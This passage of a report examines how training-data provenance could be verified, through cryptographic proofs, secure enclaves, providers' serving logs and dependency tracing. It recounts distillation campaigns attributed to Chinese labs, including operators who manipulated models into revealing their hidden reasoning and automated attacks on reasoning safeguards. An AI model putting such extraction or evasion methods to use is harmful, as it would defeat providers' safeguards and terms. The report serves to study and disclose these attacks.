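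Even the faster proofs for LoRA would be far too slow for pretraining. Ten trillion tokens make about 4.9 billion examples of 2,048 tokens each. At 13 minutes an example, the proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model with nearly all its weights frozen would take 100,000 GPUs more than a year.

Liang and colleagues proved a result about the finished model rather than its training. The lab commits to the weights, the auditor chooses some test texts, and the lab proves how well the model predicts them. They estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, based on adding up measurements of separate operations. The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took, but the proof doesn't cover the training data.

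With some proofs, a lab could answer questions about its data while keeping the data hidden. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the lab first commits to a dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then ask the lab to compute a function of their choice and prove that the answer is correct. An author could in principle learn whether the dataset contained an exact copy of her book without seeing the rest of the data. But ZkAudit takes 328 seconds per training step on an image model with 3.5 million parameters.

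### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, often called an enclave, that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The chip can also sign a statement about what it ran. For a training run, this could work as follows:

1. The lab and the auditor agree on a training program and record its hash.
2. The lab loads the program into the enclave, and the chip computes the program's hash for itself.
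3. The program hashes the starting weights and each data file as it reads them, and hashes the final weights at the end.
4. The chip signs all of these hashes with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the program's hash with the agreed one.

If the lab had trained on D3 in the enclave, D3's hash would appear in the signed statement. If it had trained on D3 somewhere else afterwards, the weights it released would no longer match the statement. Training on D3 beforehand would change the weights the enclave run started from, so the auditor also needs evidence of where the starting weights came from.

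This method should take much less computation than a mathematical proof, since the chip runs ordinary training code. Akgül and colleagues measured 3% to 6% extra running time, but they put only their control software and the program that picks the examples in the enclave, and left the gradients outside. Their figure is therefore weak evidence of how much protection would slow an entire run, with thousands of GPUs exchanging data. Nvidia has built a protected mode into its data-centre GPUs since the H100, so a lab wouldn't have to invent new chips.

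The auditor must trust the manufacturer to design the chip properly and keep its signing keys safe. She must also trust the training program, because the chip will sign an accurate statement about the program even if a bug makes the program load extra data. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring timing or power use, or by interfering with memory. In 2025, university researchers recovered signing keys from server processors by placing a device that cost under $1,000 between the processor and its memory.

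Physical attacks are particularly worrying because the lab owns the machines. Chipmakers designed enclaves mainly to protect cloud customers from software on a shared server, and Intel and AMD don't promise protection from people who can open the case. A lab that stole a key could sign any statement. Sealed racks, cameras or an independent data centre would make physical attacks harder, but the auditor would then need to trust the people running them.

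### How the methods compare

The leading labs don't publish the sizes of their models, so the last column uses a trillion parameters, the size of the largest open models released in 2025.

| Method | What it proves | What it assumes | Largest model shown | Overhead | Distance from frontier scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training transcript | The listed data probably account for most of the training | Nobody has a better attack; the verifier may see the data and can repeat segments | 1 billion parameters for memorisation; 124 million for the attacks | 1.3% of training for the tests, plus retraining | 1,000 times fewer parameters; unsuitable for reinforcement learning |
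| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | The committed data and stated method produced these weights | The cryptography and proof software are sound | 10.1 million parameters | About 18 minutes a step | 100,000 times fewer parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA | The same, for the add-on only | The same, and the starting model is acceptable | 13 billion parameters | Up to 13 minutes an example | About 75 times fewer parameters; pretraining left out |
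| Secure hardware | An approved program read these files and produced these weights | The chip, its keys, the program and the building are secure | Size not stated | 3% to 6%, for part of the software | Suitable chips exist; cost of a full run unknown |

Secure hardware looks like the most realistic option for a frontier pretraining run, though it requires the most trust in other people. Transcripts would suit a regulator with its own GPUs, and zero-knowledge proofs might soon be practical for small fine-tuning jobs where the data must stay secret. A lab could combine them, for instance by running pretraining on secure hardware and letting an auditor repeat random segments.

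All of these methods require the lab to prepare before it trains. The lab can't give an existing model a seed derived from its data, or obtain a signature for a computation that ran outside an enclave. The proof also applies only to one file of weights. Someone who uses a model through an app can't see that file, so the provider would have to prove separately that it serves the same model. Liang and colleagues note that researchers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs for this, with one proof for each response.

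### Where the data came from

Enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and training transcripts prove which bytes the training program used, but not how the lab obtained them or whether a person or a model wrote them. A lab could train on D3 in an enclave, publish a zero-knowledge proof, give an auditor a perfect transcript and pass every check, even though the vendor had no right to sell the conversations and Orrin-4 wrote 12,000 of the original answers.

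Proving which licence label an example carries doesn't prove that the label is correct. Akgül and colleagues include each example's licence in its hash and prove that the lab used only examples labelled with permitted licences. They say attempts to sneak in forbidden examples fail. That's true of an example labelled "no commercial use", but if someone at the lab or the vendor labels the same example "licensed for training", it passes. The proof shows only that nobody changed the label after the lab committed to it.

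Signed attestations from the sources could fill part of the gap. The company behind Orrin-4 would sign its answers, the contractors would sign theirs, and the vendor would pass the signatures on. When the lab's model rewrote a conversation, the lab would have to prove that the new row came from a signed original. The training program would accept only rows that traced back to valid signatures and suitable terms, and the training proof would cover this check.

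Somebody would have to run a public register of signing keys and cancel stolen ones, so that the lab could tell the company behind Orrin-4 from an impostor. Sources would also need a common format for stating their terms. Proving the rewrites with zero-knowledge proofs could take a lot of computation. Liang and colleagues estimate 131 seconds for 512 tokens, and at that rate, proving a single pass over each of the 50,000 conversations would take about 76 days on one GPU. An enclave could probably do the same job much faster.

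A signature shows who made a claim, and therefore whom to sue if it's false, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. The vendor could still sign its false statement of ownership, and a contractor could still paste in a chatbot's answer and sign it as his own.

Missing signatures are harder to deal with. The vendor could remove the company's signatures and present Orrin-4's answers as ordinary text, and the lab couldn't tell. To prevent this, the lab would have to reject all unsigned text. That's possible for purchased conversations but not for pretraining, because almost nothing on the web has a signature. Even without signatures, the company behind Orrin-4 can tell that it sold the answers, because its own log should show which account requested them.

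## Relying on providers' logs, contracts and sanctions

The company behind Orrin-4 could look up the vendor's account and read every request that produced the 12,000 answers, without needing files from the vendor or the lab that later bought the answers. Supporters of this approach want providers to police output collection themselves. A provider forbids unauthorised distillation in its terms, uses its serving log to help find offenders, and responds by closing accounts, suing, or asking a government for sanctions.

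### The case for acting at the source

Summaries, audits and proofs of training all require the developer to cooperate by writing the summary, opening its files or running the approved software. A developer that has broken a rival's terms has good reason to refuse. The provider can act without the developer's cooperation, since it already logs requests for billing and security and can close the developer's account, even if the developer is in a country where no Western auditor could inspect anything.

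A provider can also act early. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes how Anthropic found a distillation campaign by the Chinese lab MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An auditor would normally see the training data months later, if at all.

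These measures don't require a ban on distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group of leading labs, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation. An authorised customer and an unauthorised one may send identical requests, but they differ in who they are and what they agreed to, both of which the provider should know.

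### What a serving log has to hold

To accuse a company, a provider needs more than a list of requests. It has to connect the requests to a group of accounts and the accounts to the company, and then show that the company trained on the responses.

| To show that | The provider needs | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| An account was collecting outputs | Prompts, responses, model version and times | Large evaluations and bulk office jobs can look similar |
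| Several accounts acted together | Payment details, network addresses, sign-up dates and timing | Unrelated customers of one reseller may share all of these |
| They acted for a particular company | Verified identities, details of staff in the request metadata, matching evidence from other providers | Stolen identities; intermediaries that work for several companies |
| The company broke the terms | The terms in force, who accepted them and when, and any special agreement | The reseller may have accepted the terms, not the company |
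| The company trained on the responses | Usually something from outside the log | Volume alone doesn't establish purpose |

Connecting the accounts matters because each one may look ordinary. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions, according to CyberScoop. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, dates the activity from 22 April to 5 June. The average was therefore about 26 interactions per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Some accounts must have been used far more than others, but a simple daily limit would have missed many of them.

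The content of requests helps providers connect them. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself. Tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are much harder to explain as normal use.

Anthropic says that in the February cases it relied on network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to individual researchers. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of the MiniMax activity also matched the company's published product plans.

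A provider can find these patterns only if it keeps requests long enough, which conflicts with promises to some customers to delete them. It could get better evidence of identity by checking every new customer's documents, but that would drive away honest customers. Toner describes a general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to access, and says AI companies' efforts against misuse have had "mixed success".

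### What the providers have reported

According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024. In its February disclosure, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its response) and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three labs. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

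The totals had grown by the time of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September report, which accused seven Chinese labs.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected Claude's reasoning and used it to train Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as its own model's, and saved some for training |
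| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with requests from users of certain coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected Claude's reasoning, and used Claude to clean it and to score training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude to make training data |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude |
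| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Ran a reselling service through a shell company |

Most of these campaigns targeted the model's reasoning, the text it produces before its final answer. Providers hide this text or show only a summary, partly because it makes good training data. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract it that began in the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the hidden text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its stored conversations. OpenAI calls this "consistent with adversarial distillation", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording.

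OpenAI addressed the subject again on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its internal tests, automated attackers trying to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. OpenAI attributed some of the attempts to copy its models' internal reasoning to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

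Hiding a model's reasoning may not make the rest of its output much less useful to a company that collects it for training. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a teacher's coding and security work. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only what a customer would see, including summaries. OKDiario reports that the copy that saw the exact reasoning usually did better after fine-tuning. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing power tested. With less, the other copy did better.

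### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

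The agencies recommend that providers look for warning signs such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and that model companies, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see. They also recommend that providers "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers so that the data are worth less.

That last measure could harm people who have done nothing wrong. If Moonshot secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude, as Anthropic says, those customers would receive the altered answers. Anyone the provider had flagged by mistake would receive them too. Altered answers could also end up in datasets that other developers buy, with nothing in the record to show that the provider had changed them on purpose.

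Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with public facts. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models listed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the dates are wrong.

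They also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In its September report, Anthropic says the requests Moonshot relayed went overwhelmingly to Opus models, and it describes only one attempt on Fable, which Zhipu gave up. Moonshot may have got the data another way, perhaps through resellers. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run under a permissive licence. OpenAI has no serving log for copies on other people's computers, and distilling that model doesn't break ChatGPT's terms.

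The main accusation could still be true despite these problems. Several companies have reported similar activity, and the agencies may have evidence they can't publish. But the advisory is an unreliable source for which company took what from which model, and a provenance record has to get those details right.

### Volume, purpose and the denials

Serving logs are good evidence of the number and content of requests a group of accounts sent, but weaker evidence of what happened to the answers. An outside security executive quoted by CyberScoop concluded from the 28.8 million interactions attributed to Alibaba that "the goal was clearly replication". That is a reasonable guess, but resellers also send very large volumes of requests for ordinary customers. Anthropic found a reseller network with more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests, and some of the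 accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The totals aren't counts of training examples either. Moonshot relayed at least some of its 23 million exchanges to its customers as answers, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those. Zhipu used most of its exchanges from one ten-day period to clean text it had already collected.

In some cases, though, the logged requests come close to showing that a company trained on the provider's outputs. Anthropic says SenseTime's engineers used Claude to write the software for their distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. Alibaba's requests contained a fixed instruction to write out the reasoning in a form that could go into a fine-tuning set.

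Outsiders still cannot verify this themselves, because Anthropic has published totals and examples but not the underlying logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls on chips for China. It could reduce doubts about its claims by regularly depositing hashes of its logs with a third party and letting an independent examiner read a sample of the requests in confidence to check how it linked the accounts.

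China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the agencies' accusations lacked factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. People in the Chinese industry told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs also explain their progress, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*.

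The ministry's point about the technique is true, and the US agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in general, but this doesn't address the fake accounts and stolen cards. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so it can show a breach of its terms just by identifying the user. It needs proof of training only for the more serious claim that a rival's model contains capabilities taken from Claude.

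### OpenAI and Cursor

In one dispute between two American companies, the provider knew exactly who its customer was. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI and the social network X (formerly Twitter), completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion in mid-August 2026, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*.

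On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract and proposed a cut-off date of 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the agreement with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract permitted so that programmers could keep using its models longer, but said it would not supply Cursor with future models.

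OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms because of how Musk's companies had behaved before. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service, which OpenAI described as similar to xAI's own. OpenAI added that its upcoming model, Astra, gave it a new level of responsibility for how customers used its technology.

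The notice praises Cursor's team after nearly four years of working together. It doesn't accuse Cursor itself of anything or mention any suspicious pattern in its requests. OpenAI based its public case on the new owner's record, and its evidence about xAI was Musk's sworn testimony, not a serving log.

OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November, it extended that access without setting a new cut-off date, Clubic reports. SpaceX retired the Cursor name on 30 November and renamed the product Grok Build. On 2 December, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement that gives Grok Build access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters report, says the deal includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and improvements to OpenAI's safeguards. Grok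 Build responded that it was "committed to supporting a variety of third-party models".

Neither company has disclosed what the protections are. OpenAI hasn't explained its change of mind, but Clubic repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wants more revenue before it sells shares to the public, and that SpaceX would like OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. If those guesses are right, the deal is weak evidence that OpenAI's worries had gone away.

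### What could have reassured OpenAI

OpenAI hasn't said which records would have satisfied it in August. Its own log couldn't have done so, because every request from Cursor would look legitimate. When a programmer asks for help with code, the answer from OpenAI's model passes through Cursor's systems on the way back. If SpaceX later copied that answer into a training set for Grok, OpenAI's log would not show it.

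The useful records would all be on SpaceX's side. A contract could have required:

- a separate store for the outputs of OpenAI's models, closed to the teams that train Grok;
- a log of everyone who opened or copied anything in that store, with the latest hash sent to an outside firm every day;
- an inventory of the datasets behind each new Grok model, with links that would reveal any rows descended from the store;
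- a right for an independent auditor to compare the store with the inventory, interview staff and search other storage at short notice.

The auditor would have to be independent because SpaceX would be very unlikely to let a competitor read its training inventory. The auditor could also miss data left out of the inventory. An engineer could copy the outputs before they reached the separate store, and even a perfect log of that store would not show the copy. But several people would probably have to know about a large copy, and SpaceX would risk losing OpenAI's models from a product it had paid $60 billion for.

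Programmers' own code would be harder to handle. Suppose a programmer accepts ten lines from OpenAI's model, rewrites three and saves the file. If she lets Cursor train on her code, it would train on OpenAI's output as well as her own work. Cursor would have to mark the ten lines as OpenAI's when she accepted them and keep the marks on the seven unchanged lines through later edits. Otherwise the contract would need a rule for mixed files, such as excluding any file in which OpenAI's model wrote more than a stated share of the code.

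Without provenance records, terms of service rely mostly on customers' promises to follow them. xAI's breach, as OpenAI describes it, shows that even a well-known American company with similar terms of its own may break such a promise.

### Government pressure and sanctions

A provider can sue a company like SpaceX in an American court. Its main remedy against a Chinese lab that used fake accounts is to close them, and the lab can open more. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Providers have begun to share what they learn, and Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes cooperation between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Sharing should make it harder for a banned customer to move to another provider, but it is only a small penalty for the company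 behind the accounts.

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed the issue in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. ASIS International quotes him describing coordinated campaigns that use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". Members of the House of Representatives introduced the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act the same month. In July, Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reported that lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic had led Trump officials to threaten sanctions on Chinese companies.

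The think tank CNAS makes the national security argument in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). It says export controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power, which its developers are trying to overcome in several ways, including with smuggled chips. A company that can train on an American model's outputs needs less computing power of its own, so distillation weakens the controls. Just Security argues for using the government's existing legal powers, in stages of increasing severity.

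Others doubt that government action will help much. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July that technology could solve the problem, even though his company was asking for government help at the time. Uren doubts America's chances, as his title indicates. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they impose new restrictions.

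Sanctions would hurt a large company like Alibaba, which sells goods and cloud services around the world, more than losing some fake accounts. But the US government would need strong evidence before naming a company, since a mistake would harm an innocent business and make later accusations less believable. American officials raised distillation with their Chinese counterparts in Chengdu in July, and Mediafax reports that the Chinese side said it was willing to act in cases of proven theft. The two governments haven't publicly agreed on what would count as proof, but a serving log that only the accuser has read probably wouldn't be enough.

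### Resellers and second-hand conversations

Providers have the most trouble with outputs that a third party collected first. Companies that resell access to American models, often called proxy services or "transfer stations", serve customers whom the provider would refuse. According to Anthropic, many of these companies also save users' conversations without telling them, and some sell the conversations to AI labs. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors that recorded people using Claude through other companies' apps or routing services.

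In such a case, the person typing the requests wants the answers. Her requests are varied, they come at normal hours, and nobody designed them to extract anything. Detectors that look for repetitive prompts or attempts to reveal hidden reasoning would find nothing. The provider might notice that the account belongs to a reseller, but its log would not record the later sale.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax went further and set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The reseller offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, and no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded from this that MiniMax had set it up to collect training data. That is plausible, but the choice of models is circumstantial evidence, since a reseller that only wanted to make money might also sell the models that Chinese users find hardest to get.

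The vendor in the invented example collected 12,000 answers through a business account in its own name. The company behind Orrin-4 could ban the vendor for breaking its terms, but only if something drew attention to an account with such modest use. The company couldn't then recall the answers. Its log wouldn't contain the name of the lab that bought them, and that lab had never agreed to the company's terms.

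A few thousand answers, which would go unnoticed among the millions that a provider serves every day, can still be useful for training. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, government documents and company materials. According to Mediafax, one of the papers was a 2024 study in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated and processed the answers with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

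The review also included documents from companies. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described how they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce multilingual training material. In February 2026, employees of the delivery company Meituan and university researchers presented a method that used GPT-4o to help prepare smaller models to coordinate programming agents. A Chinese government programme published in January supports distillation for industrial uses but contains no instruction for companies to use American models.

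The developers wrote these papers themselves, so the papers establish that somebody trained on the outputs, which a serving log rarely can. They don't establish a breach, because OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models but allow some exceptions, and a university experiment may well be permitted. Published papers also don't reveal much about the data behind commercial models, since companies tend to publish less about those.

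If a provider and a trainer both kept records, each could supply information the other lacks. The company behind Orrin-4 has the account and the requests, while the lab has the purchase contract and the training run. An auditor who could see both sets of records would need only one more, the vendor's sales records, to trace an answer from the first request to the finished model.

### Labs that trained on other people's work

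Many authors and artists find it hard to sympathise with the providers, because these companies trained their models on enormous amounts of text without the owners' consent. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Critics ask why providers may train on novelists' work without permission but can forbid rivals to train on their models' outputs.

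The labs' best reply is that a customer has accepted a contract, while a reader of a web page usually hasn't. American courts more readily enforce terms that somebody clicked to accept than terms posted at the bottom of a page. The labs can also reply that opening an account with a stolen card is fraud, which is wrong whatever one thinks about copyright. Neither reply works against a company that buys transcripts from a vendor in good faith, since it hasn't accepted the labs' terms or faked an identity.

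Labs rely mainly on their contracts because copyright law gives them less help. In June 2025, a federal judge in the authors' case against Anthropic ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, although keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A distiller could make the same fair use argument, but it might fail because the judge wasn't considering a model built to compete directly with its source. Even so, the lab may have no copyright to assert, since the US Copyright Office won't register text written entirely by a model.

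Providers also argue that distillation poses dangers that copying a novel does not. A student model can pick up a teacher's abilities without its refusals, and Anthropic says its research found gains in dangerous biological and cyber skills even when the collected exchanges contained little on those subjects. If this finding holds up, it is a good reason to restrict output collection, whatever the labs did in the past. Anthropic's report doesn't include the details others would need to check the experiments.

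The critics are right that this approach gives authors very little. A provider's log covers the text its own models produce, not the books and web pages used to train them. An author's closest equivalent is her own website's log, which may record a visit from a developer's crawler. If the developer took her pages from Common Crawl, her log would show only Common Crawl's visit, and she would have the same problem as a provider whose outputs went through a reseller.

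## How far back the record must go

Orrin-4, which wrote 12,000 of the answers the lab bought, had training data of its own, and other models may have written some of it. Those models had training data too. A lab that traced every source would never finish its record, so it needs a rule for where to stop.

In its Model Provenance Constitution, Cisco proposes treating two models as related only if one's weights derive from the other's, directly or through distillation. Shared training data does not count. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) argue for a much wider rule, under which developers would also disclose the models that wrote, filtered or judged their data, and those models' own origins.

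A lab can check a narrow record because it has contracts with its direct suppliers and can ask them for evidence. Further back, the lab mostly repeats what others have told it. The case for a wide record is that licence terms, poisoned pages and hidden traits can pass through several steps before they reach the lab.

### Rebuilding the links from public documents

Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, tried to find out how far these chains extend. They built ModSleuth, a system that runs on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and works from public documents in four steps:

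1. It gathers a model's official documents, including technical reports, dataset pages, code and blog posts.
2. It lists every model and dataset they mention and works out which names refer to the same thing. A paper may say "Olmo 3 32B" where the code names one particular checkpoint. ModSleuth keeps both names, arranged from vague to exact, and attaches each claim to the most exact name the evidence supports.
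3. It records each link, with a description of what the earlier model or dataset contributed and the passages that support it. If sources conflict, it flags the link for review, and people settle the cases that remain unclear.
4. It repeats the process for every model and dataset it has found.

A direct dependency is anything that affects the model's weights or training, such as a dataset, a starting model, or a model that wrote or filtered the data. The definition applies to each dependency in turn, so the data used to train a filter are a direct dependency too. In the invented example, the lab's model depends directly on both the quality filter K and the 2,000 graded conversations used to train K.

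An indirect dependency influences the developers' decisions without entering training. Examples are a method they copy from another paper and a benchmark (a standard test) that helps them choose between versions. Adhikesaven and colleagues leave out ordinary citations and models that appear only for comparison.

A model can be a direct or an indirect dependency, depending on how it is used. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to judge some of Olmo 3's answers during reinforcement learning. Those judgements affected Olmo 3's weights, so Qwen3-32B is a direct dependency. If Ai2 had only used it to grade the finished model, it would have been an indirect dependency.

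### Over a thousand links

Adhikesaven and colleagues first tried to map the links by hand, but many hours on a single model didn't give them a reasonably complete picture. So they gave the task to ModSleuth and several general-purpose AI systems, and counted the links that passed a check. They chose four releases with unusually good documentation: Olmo 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, Hugging Face's small model SmolLM3, and DR Tulu, a model for writing research reports.

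| Release | Links found by ModSleuth | Most found by any other system | Longest chain | Links to other organisations' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 305 | 91 | 8 steps | 75.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 613 | 156 | 5 steps | 76.2% |
| DR Tulu | 44 | 46 | 2 steps | 82.3% |
| SmolLM3 | 98 | 77 | 3 steps | 75.6% |

ModSleuth found 1,060 links in total, compared with 314 for the best of the other systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Most of the difference comes from Olmo 3 and Nemotron. GPT-5.5 Pro did slightly better on DR Tulu.

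The check on these links was fairly weak. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the cited pages, searched for other evidence and marked each link as verified, refuted or unclear. Claude also did the extraction, so the same misreading could have passed both stages, as Adhikesaven and colleagues acknowledge. ModSleuth also could not find a link if the developer never mentioned using the model, so the true number of links is probably higher.

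Hong and colleagues traced 15 model families by hand and recorded 1,357 links for Olmo 3, 782 for SmolLM3 and 171 for DR Tulu, whose chains ran up to nine steps. These totals aren't strictly comparable with ModSleuth's, since the two teams defined links differently and ModSleuth seems to have covered only the base version of SmolLM3. Even so, the gap for DR Tulu suggests that ModSleuth missed many links.

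The percentages in the table come from a wider count of 1,654 links, which also includes links ModSleuth found while investigating other models. Of these, 1,191 were direct. Only 28 involved one model's weights descending from another's, while 350 involved operations on training data, such as writing, rewriting or filtering. A record of base models alone would therefore omit most of the ways one model influences another.

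The evidence was also scattered. In the full graph, which includes related models outside the four releases, 23.5% of the links appeared only in training code, so someone who read every paper and dataset page would have missed them.

### From Llama to SmolLM3

One of the chains runs from Meta's Llama 3 to SmolLM3:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded web pages for their educational value.
2. Hugging Face trained a small classifier on the grades.
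3. The classifier helped choose the pages for FineMath, a collection of mathematical web text.
4. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on FineMath.

SmolLM3's page mentions FineMath, FineMath's page describes the classifier, and the classifier's page mentions Llama, but SmolLM3's page does not. The EU's summary template might not require this disclosure, because it excludes the use of AI to clean data.

The link matters because the Llama 3 licence forbids using Llama or its "output or results" to "improve any other large language model", except Llama 3 itself and models derived from it. Adhikesaven and colleagues call it an open question whether this restriction covers SmolLM3.

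The grades are clearly Llama's output, and Hugging Face presumably used the classifier because better pages make a better model. But Llama affected only the choice of pages, and none of its text entered SmolLM3's training data through this chain. If the clause covers that, it might also cover a textbook that somebody found with Llama's help. The broad reading still seems to fit the wording better, since the clause refers to improving a model and not just to training on Llama's text, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

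Hugging Face made the classifier, FineMath and SmolLM3, so it would struggle to argue that it had never accepted Meta's licence. Another developer who downloaded FineMath could make that argument. The record also needs to give the exact version of Llama to show which rule applied. For Llama 3.1, Meta replaced the ban with a requirement that developers who release a model trained or improved with its outputs put "Llama" at the start of the model's name.

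Automatic licence checks could easily miss this chain. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) describes a search of Hugging Face metadata that followed links until it found nothing new, covering 3,988 models and 708 datasets. The search used the fields for a model's licence, base model and training datasets. A classifier that filtered a training dataset is neither a base model nor a dataset, so the search would probably have stopped at FineMath.

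### From Claude to DR Tulu

The main text of the DR Tulu paper says that OpenAI models generated the model's training data. An appendix adds that some fine-tuning examples came from ScholarQA, Ai2's tool for answering questions from scientific papers. ScholarQA's code calls Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Claude's outputs therefore reached DR Tulu through ScholarQA, although a reader of the main text would conclude that only OpenAI's models were involved.

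This evidence is weaker than the evidence for Llama. A default setting shows which model ScholarQA uses if nobody changes the setting, but not which model Ai2 used when it collected the examples. A log of the actual requests, with the model's name and version, would show that.

### Links the developers didn't know about

Adhikesaven and colleagues discussed their findings with the developers, and report that even the people who had made the models did not know about some of the links. All the evidence was public, but nobody had put it together.

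If Ai2 had signed a declaration that DR Tulu contained nothing from Claude, the people signing might well have believed it, and they would have told an auditor the same thing. The developers needed to record the sources of each dataset when they added it. Tracing the sources later took a specialised system and a great deal of reading.

### Where to stop

The two chains are a useful test of possible stopping rules. Under a "one step back" rule, the developer lists its datasets and whatever wrote, filtered or judged them, then stops.

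| Rule | Llama to SmolLM3 | Claude to DR Tulu |
|---|---|---|
| One step back | Record contains the classifier but not Llama | Record contains ScholarQA, and Claude only if the developer looks inside the tool |
| All direct dependencies | Record contains Llama | Record contains Claude |
| Only dependencies above a stated share of the data | Llama left out, since it wrote none of the text | Depends on how many examples came from ScholarQA |
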